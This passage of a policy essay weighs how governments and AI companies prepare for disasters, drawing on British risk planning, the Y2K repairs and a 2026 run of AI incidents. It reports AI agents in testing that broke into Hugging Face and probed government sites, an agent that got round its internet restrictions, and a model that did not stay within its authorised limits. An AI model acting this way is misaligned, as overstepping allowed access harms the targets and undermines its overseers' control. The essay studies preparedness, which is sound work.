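The minimum excludes very little. An estimated 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI disaster within two years is a hundred times higher. But it is hard to make any estimate for an event that has no precedent. Mengesha and colleagues add that British officials treat AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than as something that could cause an emergency of its own.

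The short horizon does more damage. Suppose a danger will arrive in year *T*, officials look *H* years ahead, and preparing for it takes *L* years. They first notice the danger in year *T* − *H* and are ready in year *T* − *H* + *L*, so they are late by

*L* − *H* years.

Governments and companies that look two years ahead but need five years to prepare will be three years late, however accurate their estimates are. The Thames Barrier, for example, could take thirty years to replace, so engineers who looked only two years ahead would notice the rising sea far too late to build a new one.

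The list needs limits. Without them, officials would spend their time on asteroids and volcanic winters, and ministers would ignore the result. Oliver Letwin, the minister who oversaw this work for several years, told the Inquiry that no amount of planning can prevent surprises. But he also thought it a mistake to concentrate on likelihood, because an improbable event can still have a huge impact.

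The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the British assessment in 2021, advised the government to set priorities by how much harm a disaster would do and how well the country could respond, and Hallett agrees. The government has since added broader pandemic scenarios. In 2026 it assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, assigned critics to challenge the results. Setting priorities this way suits AI better than ranking dangers by likelihood, but only if the list covers the right capabilities, since a country could be good at all 23 and still have nobody who can shut down a runaway AI system.

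### The year 2000 problem

Governments and companies responded much better to the threat that two-digit years posed to computers in 2000. A program that read 2000 as 1900 might reject a new credit card as expired or list a baby as a hundred years old. The deadline was certain and programmers understood the fault, but nobody knew how many programs contained it or how failures in one system would affect others.

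To prepare for the Y2K bug, organisations listed their computer systems, worked out which mattered most, and repaired or replaced the faulty ones. They tested the repairs by setting clocks forward and wrote plans for working without computers if the repairs failed. In 1998 President Clinton appointed John Koskinen as coordinator, and Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits when they shared information about faults. An international centre helped national coordinators exchange advice.

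The US Department of Commerce estimated that all this would cost American businesses and governments about $100 billion. Estimates for the whole world ran from $300 billion to $600 billion, but these were very rough and included new computers that companies would have bought soon anyway.

Very little went wrong. In the last days of 1999, thousands of British card machines stopped working because they checked dates several days ahead. The American military lost information from some spy satellites for a few hours. The most serious known failure was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

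Countries that had done much less also escaped serious trouble. Italy started late, and Russia spent so little that the American government let non-essential staff leave its embassy there before the new year. In a 2005 article, the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that waiting and repairing whatever failed would have been enough for many systems.

Countries that spent less may have avoided problems because other countries had paid for the repairs. They bought much of their software from companies that had already repaired it for American and British customers, and by starting late they could learn from others which devices were safe. They also generally depended less on computers.

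An example with invented numbers shows why the argument is so hard to settle. Suppose an observer begins by thinking it equally likely that the problem was serious and that it was exaggerated. A quiet January would then change her view as follows:

| Where January was quiet | Chance of this if the problem was serious | Chance of this if it was exaggerated | Her new probability that it was serious |
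|---|---|---|---|
| A country that prepared well | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| A country that did nothing and got no help from others' repairs | 20% | 95% | 17% |
| A country that did nothing but benefited from others' repairs | 70% | 95% | 42% |

An observer learns almost nothing from a country that prepared for Y2K, because she expected a quiet January there whether or not the threat was serious. She could learn much more from an unprepared country such as Italy, but only if she knows how far other countries' repairs protected it. So two well-informed people can look at Italy and reach opposite conclusions.

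The faults engineers found before the deadline are better evidence. A company whose payroll system failed when someone set the clock forward knows that its repair prevented a real failure, whatever happened in Italy. Organisations preparing for AI can collect similar evidence by recording the dangerous behaviour their tests uncover and what would have happened without the safeguards. Otherwise, if the preparations succeed, voters and shareholders may decide the money was wasted and refuse to pay next time.

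The example is also an imperfect model for AI. A bank had a strong reason to fix the year 2000 problem because it risked losing its own records, but an AI company that takes too few precautions may harm mainly other people. Mengesha argues that companies invest too little in responding to accidents because they bear the costs while everyone else gets most of the benefits.

### AI companies and governments in 2026

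By 2026 the leading AI companies had all published if-then commitments, and the events of that year gave these their first serious test.

In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Under its new policy it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). No accident or dangerous test result prompted the change, and competition seems to be the best explanation. In a close race no company has a significant lead, so a commitment with this exception offers the least protection when companies are under pressure to hurry.

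In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, METR reported in August after an independent investigation. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and only then moved to contain them.

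On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The company had defined this level beforehand, which partly explains the pause, though the breach had probably made everyone more cautious too.

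Later that month OpenAI announced it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links these measures to the breach. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. It also suspended outside hacking evaluations and some of its riskier training.

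OpenAI's measures weren't enough. On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Within days OpenAI said it was pausing all other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. On either account, OpenAI was again responding to incidents. It then acted before a public release, shelving its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, Reuters reported.

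The American government acted later. In mid-September President Trump was still rejecting guardrails for AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee safety. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The government had set no earlier trigger that required it. The accord followed a summer of incidents, a public call by Anthropic's chief executive for slower development, and polls in which most Americans wanted the same, so it is hard to tell how much it responded to the incidents and how much to the public pressure they helped create.

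In October, after the summer's incidents, Trump appointed Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The incidents can't explain New York's law on the most advanced AI models, which was complete by April. It requires developers to register from November 2026 and takes full effect in January 2027. The incidents may also have influenced METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, less than it seems. Anthropic promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but METR must have begun its eleven weeks there by about then, so the two had probably been making arrangements for some time.

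### Whether institutions learn only from shocks

These events fit the view that institutions act only after something goes wrong. OpenAI's longest pauses and the White House accord all followed incidents, while Anthropic weakened its pledge in a month without one. Mengesha notes that many researchers expect governments to accept costly restrictions only after harmful incidents or near misses.

American spending on civil defence followed a similar pattern, rising with the fear of war and falling as that fear faded. According to GAO, it rose above $900 million a year, in 1982 dollars, around the Berlin and Cuban crises of the early 1960s. By 1964 it had begun a decline that lasted until 1979, although the Soviet Union was building more nuclear weapons throughout.

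But nobody can train staff or draft a law overnight after a shock. British officials had prepared a bill for an influenza pandemic before 2020, and they adapted it into the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in less than a week. The influenza plans had failed to provide contact tracing, but they gave the government legal powers quickly. Similarly, METR could investigate the Hugging Face breach within weeks because it already had staff who knew how to study AI agents.

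Triggers that worked without a shock can help separate the two explanations. In February, five months before the breach, OpenAI treated a new coding model as "high" in hacking ability as a precaution and applied the safeguards its policy required. It still released the model, so it gave up much less than it would have by halting training. New York's law is another example, and registering is also a small burden compared with stopping work.

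The record of 2026 therefore suggests that prior plans can lead to inexpensive precautions without a shock, but that companies stopped valuable work only after one. The plans also affected what companies did once they were willing to act. When OpenAI classed Astra as "critical" in September, that category already called for tighter controls, and OpenAI limited access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The evidence is weak because it covers one year and mostly two companies, which chose much of what to disclose. Nobody can know what OpenAI would have done about Astra if its agents had never attacked Hugging Face.

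If the pattern holds, relying on shocks is dangerous even for institutions that learn from them. OpenAI resumed its largest training run on 28 August and had another incident about three weeks later. People may also learn too narrow a lesson, as British officials did when they based their worst case for new diseases on SARS. The first serious accident with a much more capable AI might leave nobody able to learn from it.

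Mengesha proposes a register in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each record what they would do in a set of imagined emergencies. A public authority would keep the register and compare the answers to look for gaps. The comparison could show, for example, that an AI company expects a cloud provider to shut down an escaped model, while the provider plans to wait for a court order. Companies might also put down a deposit that they would lose if they didn't act as promised.

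Such a register could easily fill up with fantasy documents. To guard against this in pandemic planning, Hallett recommends holding a national exercise at least every three years and publishing the results. An AI exercise could start with a 3 a.m. call from a company that has found unknown agents on its computers. The organisers would then time how long participants took to find out whose agents they were and who had the authority to switch them off.
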